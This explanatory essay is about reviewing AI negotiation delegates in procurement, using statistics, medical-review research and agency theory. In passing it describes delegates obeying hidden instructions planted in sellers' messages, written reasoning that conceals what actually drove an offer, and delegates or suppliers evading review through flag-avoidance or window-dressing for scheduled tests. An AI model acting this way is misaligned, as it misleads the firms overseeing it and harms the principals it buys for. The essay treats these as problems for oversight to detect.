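Firm B built its own alert for corporate bonds. Because of a coding mistake, the alert fired only if the firm traded the bond on the same day the price moved. This hardly mattered for popular bonds but could hide insider dealing in those that rarely traded. The system kept producing good alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator, so the firm believed it worked. Compliance staff discovered the mistake only after colleagues in the front office raised a case that had no matching alert.

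Firm C's surveillance did not receive some clients' orders on one trading venue for several years. The firm too received alerts from the rest of its business, which may have given it false confidence.

A purchasing firm could easily repeat Firm A's mistake, for instance by failing to connect the source of market prices. But it could quickly detect a trigger that never flags anything. At the −1.25 threshold, about 13% of deals in the example go to review, so if the trigger is working, the chance of 40 deals in a row without a flag is only 0.4%, and somebody should investigate a run that long.

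That check would miss Firm B's mistake, because most of its alerts still worked. The better test is to enter fictitious deals with terrible prices for each kind of purchase and see whether they all reach a reviewer. The firm should repeat this after every software change. To find a gap like Firm C's, it should compare the number of deals in the scoring system with the number of contracts in its payment records.

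The FCA also asked nine investment banks how they tested one of their alert models. Most tested it in some way every year, but about half concentrated on calibration, which mainly means adjusting values such as thresholds. Calibration doesn't help with deals that are never checked against those thresholds.

### Why flagged deals cannot reveal sensitivity

Firm B's confidence also came from looking only at the alerts that fired. A purchasing firm makes a similar mistake if it calculates the trigger's sensitivity from flagged deals alone. The trigger caught every failure the firm knows about, so sensitivity comes out at 100%. Specificity comes out at 0%, because the trigger flagged every sound deal that reviewers read.

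Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result determines who gets the more thorough examination that would show whether the test was right. In 1983 Begg and Greenes showed how to adjust for it, given an assumption about how doctors choose patients for that examination.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people. The scan is abnormal in 100 people. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

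The correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size. If 50 of 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans would have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 50 would have cancer, because one in eight of their biopsies found it. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of only 57%.

The correction assumes that the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients who looked ill, the 5 cancers in 40 biopsies would overestimate the cancer rate among everyone with a normal scan. For the same reason, a firm cannot estimate missed failures from deals that drew complaints, and has to sample the unflagged deals at random.

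*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive value does not have this problem if only the test result determined who got checked. A firm can therefore use its ordinary reviews to measure how often flagged deals are faulty. Researchers have often overlooked this distinction. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a survey of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them.

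### Reading the deals that did not trigger

The most convincing way to measure sensitivity is to read every record. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this for 480 randomly chosen patients who had taken antifungal drugs at a hospital in Guangzhou. It used 21 triggers, including abnormal blood tests, rashes and the use of allergy drugs.

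| | Harm from the drug | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 138 | 178 | 316 |
| Not triggered | 4 | 160 | 164 |

The triggers therefore had a sensitivity of 138/142, or 97.2%, and a specificity of 47.3%. Of the triggered patients, 43.7% had suffered harm. Meng and colleagues could count the 4 harmed patients the triggers missed only because they also reviewed the 164 untriggered records.

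The sensitivity is probably overstated. Low potassium and a high blood level of the drug counted as both triggers and harms, so the triggers could hardly miss them. The reviewers also judged 90% of the harmful events only "possibly" related to the drug. Even so, staff voluntarily reported harm in only 0.8% of the hospital's antifungal patients over the same two years, while the record review found it in nearly 30%. A firm that relied on complaints might miss failures on a similar scale.

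Few firms will read every deal, so they will need a random audit. In the purchasing example, 870 deals a month go unflagged and 2.3% of them are faulty, close to the 2.4% of untriggered patients whom Meng and colleagues found to have suffered harm. If the firm reads 200 of the 870, it should expect to find four or five failures. It can then estimate sensitivity as

sensitivity = C / (C + N × x/n)

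where C is the number of failures that the trigger caught, N the number of unflagged deals, n the number audited and x the number of failures found in the audit. With C = 30, N = 870 and n = 200, the estimate depends heavily on luck.

| Failures found in 200 deals | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 8 | 46% |

The true figure is 60%, and about nine audits in ten would find between 2 and 8 failures. Cronin and Vickers's cancer example has the same problem. If the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77% instead of 57%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds so few missed cases.

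Even if an audit of 200 deals finds no failures, the trigger could still be missing about 13 a month (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The audit is also expensive. At $20 each, 200 reviews cost $4,000, and the failures the audit catches are worth only about $920. Reading 50 deals a month for a year would be more affordable and produce a better estimate, usually between 51% and 72%. The net cost would be about $770 a month, ignoring any deterrent effect. But the estimate assumes the delegate stays the same all year, so the firm should start a new count when the supplier changes the underlying model.

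The firm should draw the sample from its payment records rather than the scoring system, which may be missing some deals. Reviewers should also read unflagged deals as thoroughly as flagged ones, because skimming them would make the trigger look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that sensitivity and specificity both look too high when people with positive results get a better follow-up test than people with negative results.

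### Deals that only just escape review

Reviewers can find more failures by concentrating on deals that almost set off the trigger. In the example, 124 deals a month score between −1.25 and −0.75, and about 9 of them (7%) are faulty, compared with 1.5% of the 746 deals with better scores.

Reading these deals also tests whether the threshold is in the right place. At the break-even point of −1.25, 10% of deals should be faulty. If reviewers find faults in 15% of the deals that just missed being flagged, the firm should flag more deals. If they find faults in almost none, the firm is probably flagging too many.

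But this sample can't replace an audit of all the unflagged deals, because 11 of the 20 missed failures have scores better than −0.75. The firm could instead divide its 200 audits between the groups, reading 80 deals that were nearly flagged and 120 of the other unflagged deals. To estimate the total number of missed failures, it would multiply each group's failure rate by the number of deals in that group and add the results. With this design, the firm would find seven or eight failures a month instead of four or five, and estimate sensitivity about as precisely as before.

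It would be a mistake for a purchasing firm to read almost none of the deals with good prices, since that is also where it would find good results that came from luck or lying. Cronin and Vickers showed the problem with such uneven checking in simulated medical studies of 5,000 people. About 10% had a thorough examination for a disease, ranging from 0.6% of those with the lowest test scores to 34% of those with the highest. The test's accuracy was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. The true figure was 75%, but the middle 95% of estimates, even after correction for the uneven checking, ranged from 58% to 86%. So few low scorers were examined that one or two cases missed by the test could change the estimate drastically.

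### If software reads every deal

The firm has to sample negotiations because human reviewers are expensive. If software could read every negotiation cheaply and recognise faults, the firm might not need an outcome trigger.

The simplest software looks for fixed patterns, as Liu's did. It treated the principal's limit as disclosed if the figure appeared in the same sentence as words such as "the lowest we can accept". Liu tightened two definitions after finding false positives, including sentences that repeated an offer the counterparty had made. The rules also miss paraphrases and cannot detect when a delegate's pattern of concessions gives away the limit. Liu did not check the detectors against human readings, so their error rates are unknown.

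A language model acting as a judge could look for a wider range of faults, including lies. Liu released instructions for such a judge but left the judge out of the published results, so the benchmark doesn't measure its reliability. The purchasing example shows how much reliability matters. The table assumes that an AI judge reads all 1,000 deals, with sensitivity and specificity both at 80% or both at 95%, and that human reviewers then read the deals it flags. The costs exclude the software.

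| Method | Human reviews | Failures caught | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome trigger at −1.25 | 131 | 30 | $3,380 |
| AI judge at 80% | 230 | 40 | $3,400 |
| AI judge at 80%, with outcome scores | 120 | 38 | $5,140 |
| AI judge at 95% | 95 | 48 | $7,600 |
| AI judge at 95%, with outcome scores | 84 | 47 | $7,720 |

The 80% judge catches more failures than the trigger but raises so many false alarms that the firm gains almost nothing by switching. Using both is much better. The firm would review deals the judge flagged if they scored below about −0.3, and deals the judge passed only if they scored below about −2.2. With the 95% judge, the outcome score adds just $120 a month, and the firm could reasonably stop using it as a trigger.

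These calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the price. They also cover only faults that tend to make the price worse. The outcome score does not help detect leaked passports or unapproved documents, so even a mediocre judge would be an improvement there.

A judge could miss other faults however well it reads. The messages may not reveal a cheaper seller whom the delegate never approached, but a comparison with market prices might. A judge also reads the same messages as the delegate, including any hidden instructions. Liu's delegates followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them, and a judge built on a similar model might be vulnerable too. The outcome score avoids this vulnerability because it depends on the contract price and outside comparisons.

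A firm can find out how good its judge is by having people read a random sample of deals, including some the judge passed. If it checks only the deals the judge flagged, it will have the same verification bias as before.

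## How the review examines the delegate's decisions

Deals reach a reviewer through a trigger, a random audit or a complaint. In each case, the reviewer has to judge whether the delegate chose sensibly given what it knew.

Suppose a delegate buys 60 computer monitors at $236 each. The firm expected to pay $200, and such prices have a spread of $16, so the deal scores −2.25 and goes to review. The firm had authorised up to $260 per monitor and asked for delivery within eight days. The reviewer has to preserve the record, work out what the delegate knew at each choice, score the choices, find the cause and decide on a remedy.

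### Preserving the record

For the monitors, the record should contain:

- the mandate, meaning what to buy, the price limit, the deadline and the steps that need approval
- the firm's instructions, and any standing instructions that the supplier added
- every message and offer, with its time
- every tool call, meaning each request the delegate sent to other software such as a price database, with the answer it got
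- any reasoning the model wrote before acting
- the exact version of the model and its settings

The system should save the tools' answers when the delegate receives them, because databases change. A reviewer who looks up monitors three weeks later might find them at $185, which is not the price the delegate saw. The system should also record the model version, because the reviewer may want to rerun the delegate, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

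The record should also show which text the model received at each step. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long negotiation the surrounding software may shorten or drop early messages. A reviewer who reads the full correspondence might conclude that the delegate ignored an instruction that the software had already removed.

### What the delegate knew at each choice

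The reviewer next divides the negotiation into choices and lists what the delegate knew when it made each one.

| Choice | What the delegate knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sellers | The firm had approved three sellers | Asked all three for quotes |
| 2. First offer to seller A | A had stock and quoted $242. The database gave $198, two months old | Offered $190 |
| 3. Seller B | B quoted $205 with delivery in 12 days, four days late | Dropped B without asking about faster delivery |
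| 4. Second offer to A | A wrote that another customer wanted the stock and the price would expire at 5 p.m. | Offered $225 |
| 5. Closing | A asked for $240, and seller C had not replied | Offered $236, which A accepted |

The reviewer leaves later discoveries out of this table. Suppose the reviewer phones B and learns that B could have delivered in five days for an extra $9 a monitor. Failing to ask was a mistake whatever B would have answered, so this fact doesn't make the choice worse. The reviewer will need the fact later to calculate what the mistake cost.

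The Ottawa study, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, prepared its cases in a similar way. A doctor and a nurse each summarised the events before a death, and another doctor combined the summaries without judging whether the care was appropriate. Other doctors then rated the death from this account. But the summaries also described everything their writers thought could have gone better, which probably steered the raters towards those points, so a plain timeline would be safer.

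### Scoring the choices

The firm should write its review criteria before anyone opens the record. If the only question on the form is whether the delegate negotiated well, many reviewers will base their answer on the price.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an experiment with AI agents buying and selling consumer goods, suggests four faults to check for. Some agents exceeded their budget or sold below cost, some offered more than the retail price, and some kept negotiating without end. Buyers with generous budgets also settled more readily, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price. The reviewer can find the first three faults by arithmetic or counting messages. The firm can check for the fourth by rerunning the delegate with a limit of $220 instead of $260 and seeing whether it bargains harder.

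*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers more precise measures. Its test, TERMS-Bench, had each of 13 models negotiate prices 1,800 times against a simulated counterpart. A statistical program chose the counterpart's prices and decided when it would accept or walk away, and a language model only put those decisions into words. The researchers therefore knew the counterpart's reservation price, how urgently it wanted a deal and how aggressive it was. They could score how much surplus the agent captured, whether it refused when no acceptable deal existed, how accurately it estimated the counterpart's position, and whether it broke any rules.

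Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of possible deals, so agreement rates hardly distinguished them. Their surplus shares ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share and broke no serious rules, while GLM-5.1 had the second-highest but broke a serious rule in 1.3% of negotiations.

A reviewer of a live deal doesn't know the seller's limit, so they can't calculate most of these scores. The reviewer can still see rule-breaking and the pattern of concessions in the record, and can express each concession as a share of the distance left to the principal's limit. In the monitor purchase, the move from $190 to $225 used half of the $70 available, and the move to $236 used 31% of the remaining $35.

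A large concession can be a good move, so the review should mark one down only when nothing the delegate has learned justifies it. Zhang and colleagues also tested simple rules that conceded a fixed share of the remaining distance each time. Conceding 30% captured 0.39 of the surplus, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini did, while conceding only 10% or 1% captured less than 0.30.

Reviewers should therefore look at the message just before each jump. In TERMS-Bench, some counterparts wrote messages that hinted at their real attitude, while others wrote neutral ones. All 13 models captured 0.009 to 0.063 less surplus when the hints were present, although for four of them the difference could be chance. The hints should have helped, but the models conceded too much to friendly counterparts and bargained erratically under pressure.

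The monitor delegate passes on choices 1, 2 and 5. It fails on choice 3 because it dropped a much cheaper seller without asking an obvious question. It also fails on choice 4, where it raised its offer by $35 after an unverified claim and never mentioned that it had a quote of $205.

### Hiding the price from the first reviewer

Written criteria are not enough, because reviewers may still show the outcome bias seen in the heart-operation ratings. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, looked for the same bias in doctors. They took 21 cases of harm from anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only the outcome, from a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse. They then had 112 anaesthetists judge the care. Since the care is identical in both versions, a consistent difference between the ratings must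 come from the outcome.

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* used the same approach in 2023 with 62 doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence. The trainees' decisions scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 or less counts as insufficient. Most of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's process. A reviewer can therefore discuss only process and still reach a verdict that depends partly on the result.

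A bad outcome may lower reviewers' ratings less when the decision was clearly good. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, 191 clinicians, mostly emergency doctors, rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a headache case that the researchers had written as an example of excellent care. This is only one case, but it suggests that hiding the outcome matters most for debatable decisions, which are also the ones that need a human reviewer.

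Telling reviewers to ignore the result probably won't work. Some participants in Baron and Hershey's experiments said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but their ratings were affected anyway. Participants also rated a gamble more favorably when the option the person had turned down went badly. The first reviewer of the monitor deal should therefore also not know what B charged other customers the following week.

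A better approach is to show the first reviewer the record one choice at a time, with the closing price removed, and ask for a score before revealing what happened next. For diagnostic mistakes, PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, similarly recommends that an independent panel assess the process in a structured way without knowing the outcome. Applying this advice to negotiations is an extrapolation.

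If reviewers receive only triggered deals, they will know that each result was abnormal without seeing it, so the firm should mix in ordinary deals. In the purchasing example, a threshold of −1.25 produces 131 reviews a month, and the firm could add the 50 deals from its random audit at no extra cost. Triggered deals would still make up 72% of the records. Reducing that share to half would take another 81 ordinary deals and cost $1,620 a month, nearly half the trigger's net benefit. The audit deals, along with any deals that looked suspiciously good, are probably enough.

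No arrangement hides the result completely. Someone who reads that A quoted $242 and the delegate had already offered $225 can guess the final price to within a few dollars. An experienced buyer will also recognise $242 as expensive. If the delegate disclosed its limit halfway through, the rest of the negotiation is easy to predict.

After the first reviewer has submitted scores, the firm can reveal the price. Anyone who then wants to change a score should have to justify the change with a new fact other than the price. The firm could also measure its reviewers' bias by taking a few old records, writing a second ending for each, and giving each version to half the reviewers.

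### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers who don't know the price can still disagree. In the Ottawa study, 13 doctors rated how preventable 480 deaths were on a scale from 0 to 100, with four doctors rating each death. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between cases. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* reports a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four.

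These two figures are hard to reconcile. The Spearman–Brown formula, the usual one for averaging independent ratings, raises a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer to only 0.39 for four. Reaching 0.68 would take about 13 reviewers. Four may not be enough for a firm whose reviewers are similarly inconsistent.

The firm's reviewers may well do better than the Ottawa doctors because their task is easier. The doctors had to guess whether a patient would have lived with better care, while anyone can check whether the delegate asked B about faster delivery. The study recommends concentrating on specific processes related to the causes of harm. The firm can test whether its reviewers do better by having two people score the same 50 records and comparing the results.

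Having a second person check every finding may cost more than it saves. Of the 131 deals that go to review each month, 30 contain a fault. A reviewer who recognises 70% of faults, and wrongly finds fault in 10% of sound deals, will report about 31 faults, of which ten are false. If a second, equally accurate reviewer must confirm each finding, only one false finding will remain, but the second reviewer will also reject six real faults. At $20 a review and $200 for each real fault rejected, the check costs about $1,880 a month. It saves money only if acting on a false finding does more than about $200 of damage. Rewording an instruction probably does less damage than that, while suspending the delegate probably does more, so the firm could require a second reviewer only for drastic remedies.

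This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both know that the price was terrible, they will tend to make the same mistake, and their agreement will be weak evidence about the delegate.

### Whether written reasoning shows how the delegate decided

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose that just before offering $225 for the monitors, the delegate wrote, "$225 is close to the market price and keeps the negotiation moving." It did not mention A's claim about another customer. The reviewer can't tell from this whether the claim influenced the offer.

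Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. A model generates its reasoning the same way it generates any other text, so the reasoning can be plausible and relevant but still leave out something important.

A delegate's written reasoning can be much better than its behaviour. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models play 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflicted, and scored each model's actions, written reasoning and messages separately. In the games with hidden information, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94 for its reasoning, 78 for its actions and 58 for its messages. The study also found models that cooperated while their reasoning was opportunistic, which nobody could have seen from the actions alone. But the reasoning scores came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which judged only how good the text looked.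 Reasoning with a high score may not have caused the action.

TERMS-Bench provides more direct evidence about one part of the reasoning, because agents had to write down their estimates of the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and attitude in every round. Of the 13 models, Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates but ranked ninth in surplus.

Zhang and colleagues then told some models the truth and measured how much this closed the gap to the best strategy the researchers could compute. It closed only about 2% of the gap for GPT-4o-mini but more than the whole gap for Claude Opus 4.7, which is possible because the computed strategy is an approximation. The reviewer can therefore infer very little from a correct estimate in GPT-4o-mini's reasoning about why it made its next offer. Opus 4.7 apparently does use the information it has, at least when that information is certain.

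A firm can test an explanation by rerunning the delegate. It restores the monitor negotiation to the moment before the second offer, runs it 20 times with A's claim about another customer and 20 times without, and compares the offers. Suppose they average $224 with the claim and $205 without it, with a standard deviation of $10 in each group. The $19 difference is about six standard errors, so the claim clearly raised the offer, although it did not appear in the delegate's reasoning. A single rerun would be weak evidence, because models often respond differently to the same text.

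Asking the delegate to explain itself after the deal is less useful than reading its original reasoning. The delegate will read the transcript and write an explanation that fits, much as an outsider would. However, some suppliers provide only a summary of the original reasoning, which may leave out the part relevant to the review.

The delegate's written reasoning is still worth keeping. If the delegate wrote that the client could afford $260, so there was no need to push for a better price, the reviewer has good reason to suspect a fault and test for it. Such reasoning is better evidence that a fault exists than that none does. The reviewer should score the delegate's actions before reading its reasoning, because a fluent justification can make a poor choice look sensible.

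### Finding the cause

The reviewer still has to find out why the delegate made its two mistakes with the monitors and how much those mistakes cost. B would have charged $214 a monitor with faster delivery, so failing to ask cost $22 a monitor, or $1,320 in total.

Suppose the reviewer also phones the office that ordered the monitors and learns that it didn't need them for a month. The eight-day deadline was the order form's default. With the correct date, the delegate could have bought from B at $205, saving $31 a monitor, or $1,860 in total.

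These two amounts overlap, so they should not be added. B would have won the order if either the delegate had asked about delivery or the form had shown the right date. Either correction alone would have prevented most of the overpayment, but the firm should make both because the next purchase may contain only one of the mistakes.

Instructions can greatly affect results even when everyone wants the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, participants wrote instructions for AI agents that bought and sold the same used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller traded the car in for $18,000 and the buyer paid a dealer $22,000, so each pair was bargaining over the $4,000 difference. All participants earned more if their agents captured more of it, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

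The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and numerical summaries of the wording of their instructions explained 63%. Switching to better models made little difference. Participants received examples of good and bad instructions. According to Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk on the experiment, the good examples described a strategy and the overall goal, while the bad ones only set strict limits such as a maximum price.

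Instructions probably vary less within one firm because departments share templates, but a bad instruction in a shared template affects every purchase that uses it. Imas and colleagues use the term "specification hazard" for problems that arise when instructions are incomplete and nobody fully knows what the model will pursue in the gaps.

The reviewer can separate the delegate's fault from the principal's by asking whether a competent human buyer would have made the same choice with the same instructions. An eight-day deadline is ordinary, so the delegate had no reason to question it. But most human buyers would have asked B for faster delivery.

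Reruns can check this judgement, but they need stand-ins for the sellers. TERMS-Bench lets a firm supply its own products and price history to a simulated counterpart. Using 831 products sold on Amazon left the ranking of the 11 tested models nearly unchanged (rank correlation 0.90). The firm could run the delegate with the old and the corrected instructions and see which faults disappear.

### What hospitals learned from reviewing bad results

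For over a century, hospitals have had to ask what causes a bad result. The American surgeon Ernest Codman tracked complications and deaths at his hospital in the early 1900s. *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds* (Churchill, Murphy and Smith, 2020) describes his proposal for an "end-result card" that would list the errors in each case, with a committee to follow them up. Other doctors resisted because they were reluctant to involve outsiders, but the idea developed into the morbidity and mortality conference.

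Many programmes no longer say they choose cases for these conferences mainly by outcome. Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (2015) surveyed 151 American emergency medicine training programmes in *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*. Asked for their most important criterion in choosing a case, 49% named the presence of an error regardless of outcome, 28% the severity of the outcome, 19% an interesting disease and 4% a referral from another department.

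However, a programme can choose only from the cases it finds. In the same survey, 85% of programmes found cases through emails from staff and 79% through the hospital's reporting system, while 64% regularly reviewed deaths in the emergency department and 55% reviewed patients who had to come back. An error that did no harm will enter the discussion only if somebody notices and reports it. A purchasing firm has the same problem with deals that turned out well by luck despite the delegate's errors.

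Some hospitals have tried to widen the selection of cases they review. Churchill and colleagues describe a proposal to sort cases by whether they succeeded and whether the result was expected, then discuss the unexpected successes and failures, much like a trigger with an upper and a lower threshold. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) describes a Dutch surgical department that reviews every patient it discharged the previous week. This shows the team how often things go well, but few purchasing firms could review every negotiation.

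The conferences have also moved away from blame. Traditionally, they identified the person responsible and invited criticism from colleagues and superiors. Newer ones often use root cause analysis, which traces a bad result back to conditions that made it likely. A common tool is a diagram that sorts contributing factors under people, policy, procedure, equipment, environment and other. De Vos and colleagues advise against conclusions such as "be more careful next time" and recommend discussing what would help staff be careful. But one children's surgery department that reorganised its conference to find system causes still classed 79% of failures as individual.

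Reviewers can make the mistake of always blaming the model. They might add an instruction to negotiate harder but leave the order form unchanged, so the next office would again get an eight-day deadline it doesn't need.

The evidence that conferences help patients is thin. Churchill and colleagues found no quantitative data showing that the newer format benefits patients. Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, reviewed seven studies of conferences that brought several professions together, and none of the studies had a control group. One hospital's rating for heart surgery rose from one star to three after monthly conferences began, but the conferences were part of a larger improvement project.

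One hospital centre in Ottawa introduced 45 policy changes after its departments adopted a structured conference, compared with none before. This suggests the meetings led to action, but the changes may not have been useful.

After another hospital adopted a structured format, the share of complications that most participants judged avoidable rose from 23% to 54%. It seems more likely that the new format helped participants notice avoidable causes, or made them stricter, than that the surgeons became so much worse. Likewise, if reported faults jump after a firm changes its review form, its delegate has not necessarily deteriorated. To check, the firm could have reviewers score some old records with the new form.

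Many conferences also fail to follow up on the problems they find. Only 47% of the programmes that Aaronson and colleagues surveyed had a formal process for dealing with system problems, and only 11% of respondents believed that the problems always led to change. Follow-up is easier for a firm, because a corrected instruction applies to every later deal without anyone having to remember it. But somebody still has to make the correction, so each review should record who is responsible for it and when it is due.

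### Five verdicts

The same price of $236 could lead to any of five verdicts, depending on the record.

| Verdict | What the record might show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound process and bad luck | The firm really needed the monitors in eight days. The delegate asked B and C about faster delivery, and neither could manage it | Close the review and change nothing |
| Delegate's fault | The delegate dropped B without asking about delivery | Change its procedure, limit what it may buy without approval, or report the fault to the supplier |
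| Principal's faulty instructions | The order form gave a deadline that nobody needed | Correct the form and check other recent orders |
| Manipulation by the counterparty | A's quote contained hidden text telling the delegate to ignore other sellers | Block such text, complain to A and review earlier deals with A |
| Wrong baseline | A new import duty had raised the price of all monitors to about $230 | Update the baseline and rescore recent deals |

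Bad luck and a wrong baseline are easy to confuse because the delegate did nothing wrong in either case. They differ in whether the next purchase will have the same problem. The shortage at two sellers is temporary, but the duty will make every monitor purchase look bad until the firm updates its baseline.

It can also be hard to tell manipulation from the delegate's fault. Sellers often claim that another customer is interested, and a competent buyer should be able to cope with that, so giving in to A's claim was the delegate's fault. A seller that uses hidden instructions, however, has interfered with how the delegate works. Even then, the firm may need to fix a weakness in the delegate as well as deal with the seller.

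The review form should allow more than one verdict per deal. The original monitor purchase should get two, one for the delegate's fault and one for the principal's faulty instructions. The firm should remove the default date from the order form and require the delegate to ask about faster delivery before it drops a cheaper seller.

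## How delegates and their suppliers adapt to the trigger

Both remedies for the monitor purchase, the corrected order form and the new rule about delivery, work even if the prospect of review doesn't change the delegate's behavior. They are examples of detection, in which a reviewer finds a fault, somebody fixes it, and later deals improve.

Reviews can also deter faults, because people may behave better when they know a review might follow. For example, a human buyer may get a second quote because the finance department sometimes checks. Deterrence can prevent faults that no reviewer would have found, but people may instead learn to avoid the trigger without avoiding the fault.

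### Which results to investigate

Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, studies when a principal who has seen the results of an agent's work should pay for more information about what the agent did. The principal can choose reviews partly at random, but Dye finds that in a variety of settings the best policy is to investigate every result below a cut-off and none above it.

Theories of this kind usually assume that the principal sees the result but not the agent's effort, and that careless work makes bad results more likely. They also assume that a review costs money and reveals something about the effort, and that the agent cares about pay, expects the reviews and adjusts to them. The principal also has to carry out the promised reviews, even when they seem pointless.

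Suppose a buyer saves $30 worth of effort on each order by skipping the second quote. The firm has the budget to review 10% of soundly decided deals, and a review always shows whether the buyer got the quote. If the firm picks deals at random, it catches a careless buyer 10% of the time, so the penalty must exceed $300 to make carelessness unprofitable. The firm could instead review the deals with the worst scores. In the purchasing example, where sound deals average 0 and faulty ones −1.5, a threshold of −1.28 would still send 10% of sound deals to review but would catch 59% of careless ones, so a penalty of just over $51 would be enough.

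Reviews can also vary in depth. In *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, Kim and Suh (1992) let the principal choose how much to spend on each review. They assume that each extra dollar buys less information than the one before, and find that the principal should spend less when the result is better.

The pattern is similar when reviews serve only to detect faults. Suppose a reviewer finds half of all faults in the first $7 of review time, and half of those that remain in each further $7. If catching a fault is worth $200 and 5% of deals are faulty, the firm should spend about $7 on a deal at −1.25, $16 on one at −2 and $25 on one at −3. The firm would therefore do better to review the milder cases quickly than to review every flagged deal in full.

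Young (1986), in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, argues for investigating both tails, so that unusually good results also lead to a review. This could matter when a delegate lies to sellers. If a lie improves the price by half a standard deviation, a system with only a lower threshold of −1.28 standard deviations flags 10% of honest deals but only 4% of those involving the lie, so lying makes a review less likely.

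### A delegate without a wage

Several of these assumptions hold for an AI delegate, but it earns no wage and doesn't save itself effort by skipping a quote. Past reviews, however severe their verdicts, have no effect on a delegate whose model and instructions stay the same.

Deterrence therefore has to work through something that does change. The supplier can train the next version of the model on outcome scores or review verdicts. The firm can replace a delegate with too many flagged deals. The contract can make the supplier's fee depend on what reviewers find, in which case the supplier is the agent in Dye's theory and the delegate is its product.

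A firm might also tell the delegate in its instructions that people will review bad deals. The delegate may respond to this warning, since it responds to other instructions. The firm can test this by running the same simulated purchases with and without the warning.

None of these routes requires the delegate to intend anything. If a firm tries ten delegates and keeps the one with the fewest flags, it may have picked the one that walks away from difficult sellers.

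Deterrence requires a firm to keep the reviews it promised, even when detection alone would justify fewer. If a penalty works perfectly, the buyer always gets the second quote and every review finds nothing. A firm interested only in detection should then review fewer deals, as the cost rule for the threshold implies. But if the faults disappeared because the supplier feared a penalty, cutting the reviews would remove its reason to behave well. The firm therefore needs to know why the base rate of faults fell, because a corrected order form stays correct without further reviews but a supplier's caution may not last.

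Suppliers may also care more about their reputation than about any single fee. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a firm whose profits are proportional to its reputation, meaning the public's belief that its quality is high. Quality changes partly by chance and partly with the firm's effort, and each inspection reveals the firm's current quality to everyone. The regulator pays for inspections but imposes no fines.

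If the regulator mainly wants to encourage effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance each day regardless of when the last inspection was. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect on a fixed schedule, because checking again soon after an inspection reveals little. When both matter, the best policy combines the two. After each inspection, the firm is exempt from further inspections for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times.

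Firms can prepare for scheduled inspections, a practice Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". A supplier that knew a customer would test its delegate every January could run a more expensive model that month. The theory concerns inspections that don't depend on recent results, so it is a better guide to testing suppliers than to reviewing individual deals. A firm that suspects its supplier of cutting corners should test at unpredictable times, with no guaranteed break after each test.

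### Transplant centres under a survival threshold

The United States ran a large outcome-triggered regime for kidney transplants from 2007 to 2019. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, flagged transplant centres whose patients' survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a rigorous review and could lose its Medicare contract, which might force it to close.

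*Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming* (Akin and Heumann, 2026) summarises the medical research on how transplant centres responded. Outcomes improved, particularly at centres that had performed badly. But centres that expected sanctions also removed high-risk patients from their waiting lists and turned down high-risk kidneys. Both practices would raise a centre's survival rate even if its care stayed the same.

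Kidney centres had an unusual opportunity to do this because their patients can survive on dialysis. Patients removed from a liver waiting list usually die soon afterwards, so liver centres selected patients this way less often. The practice still harmed kidney patients, since people generally live longer with a transplant than on dialysis.

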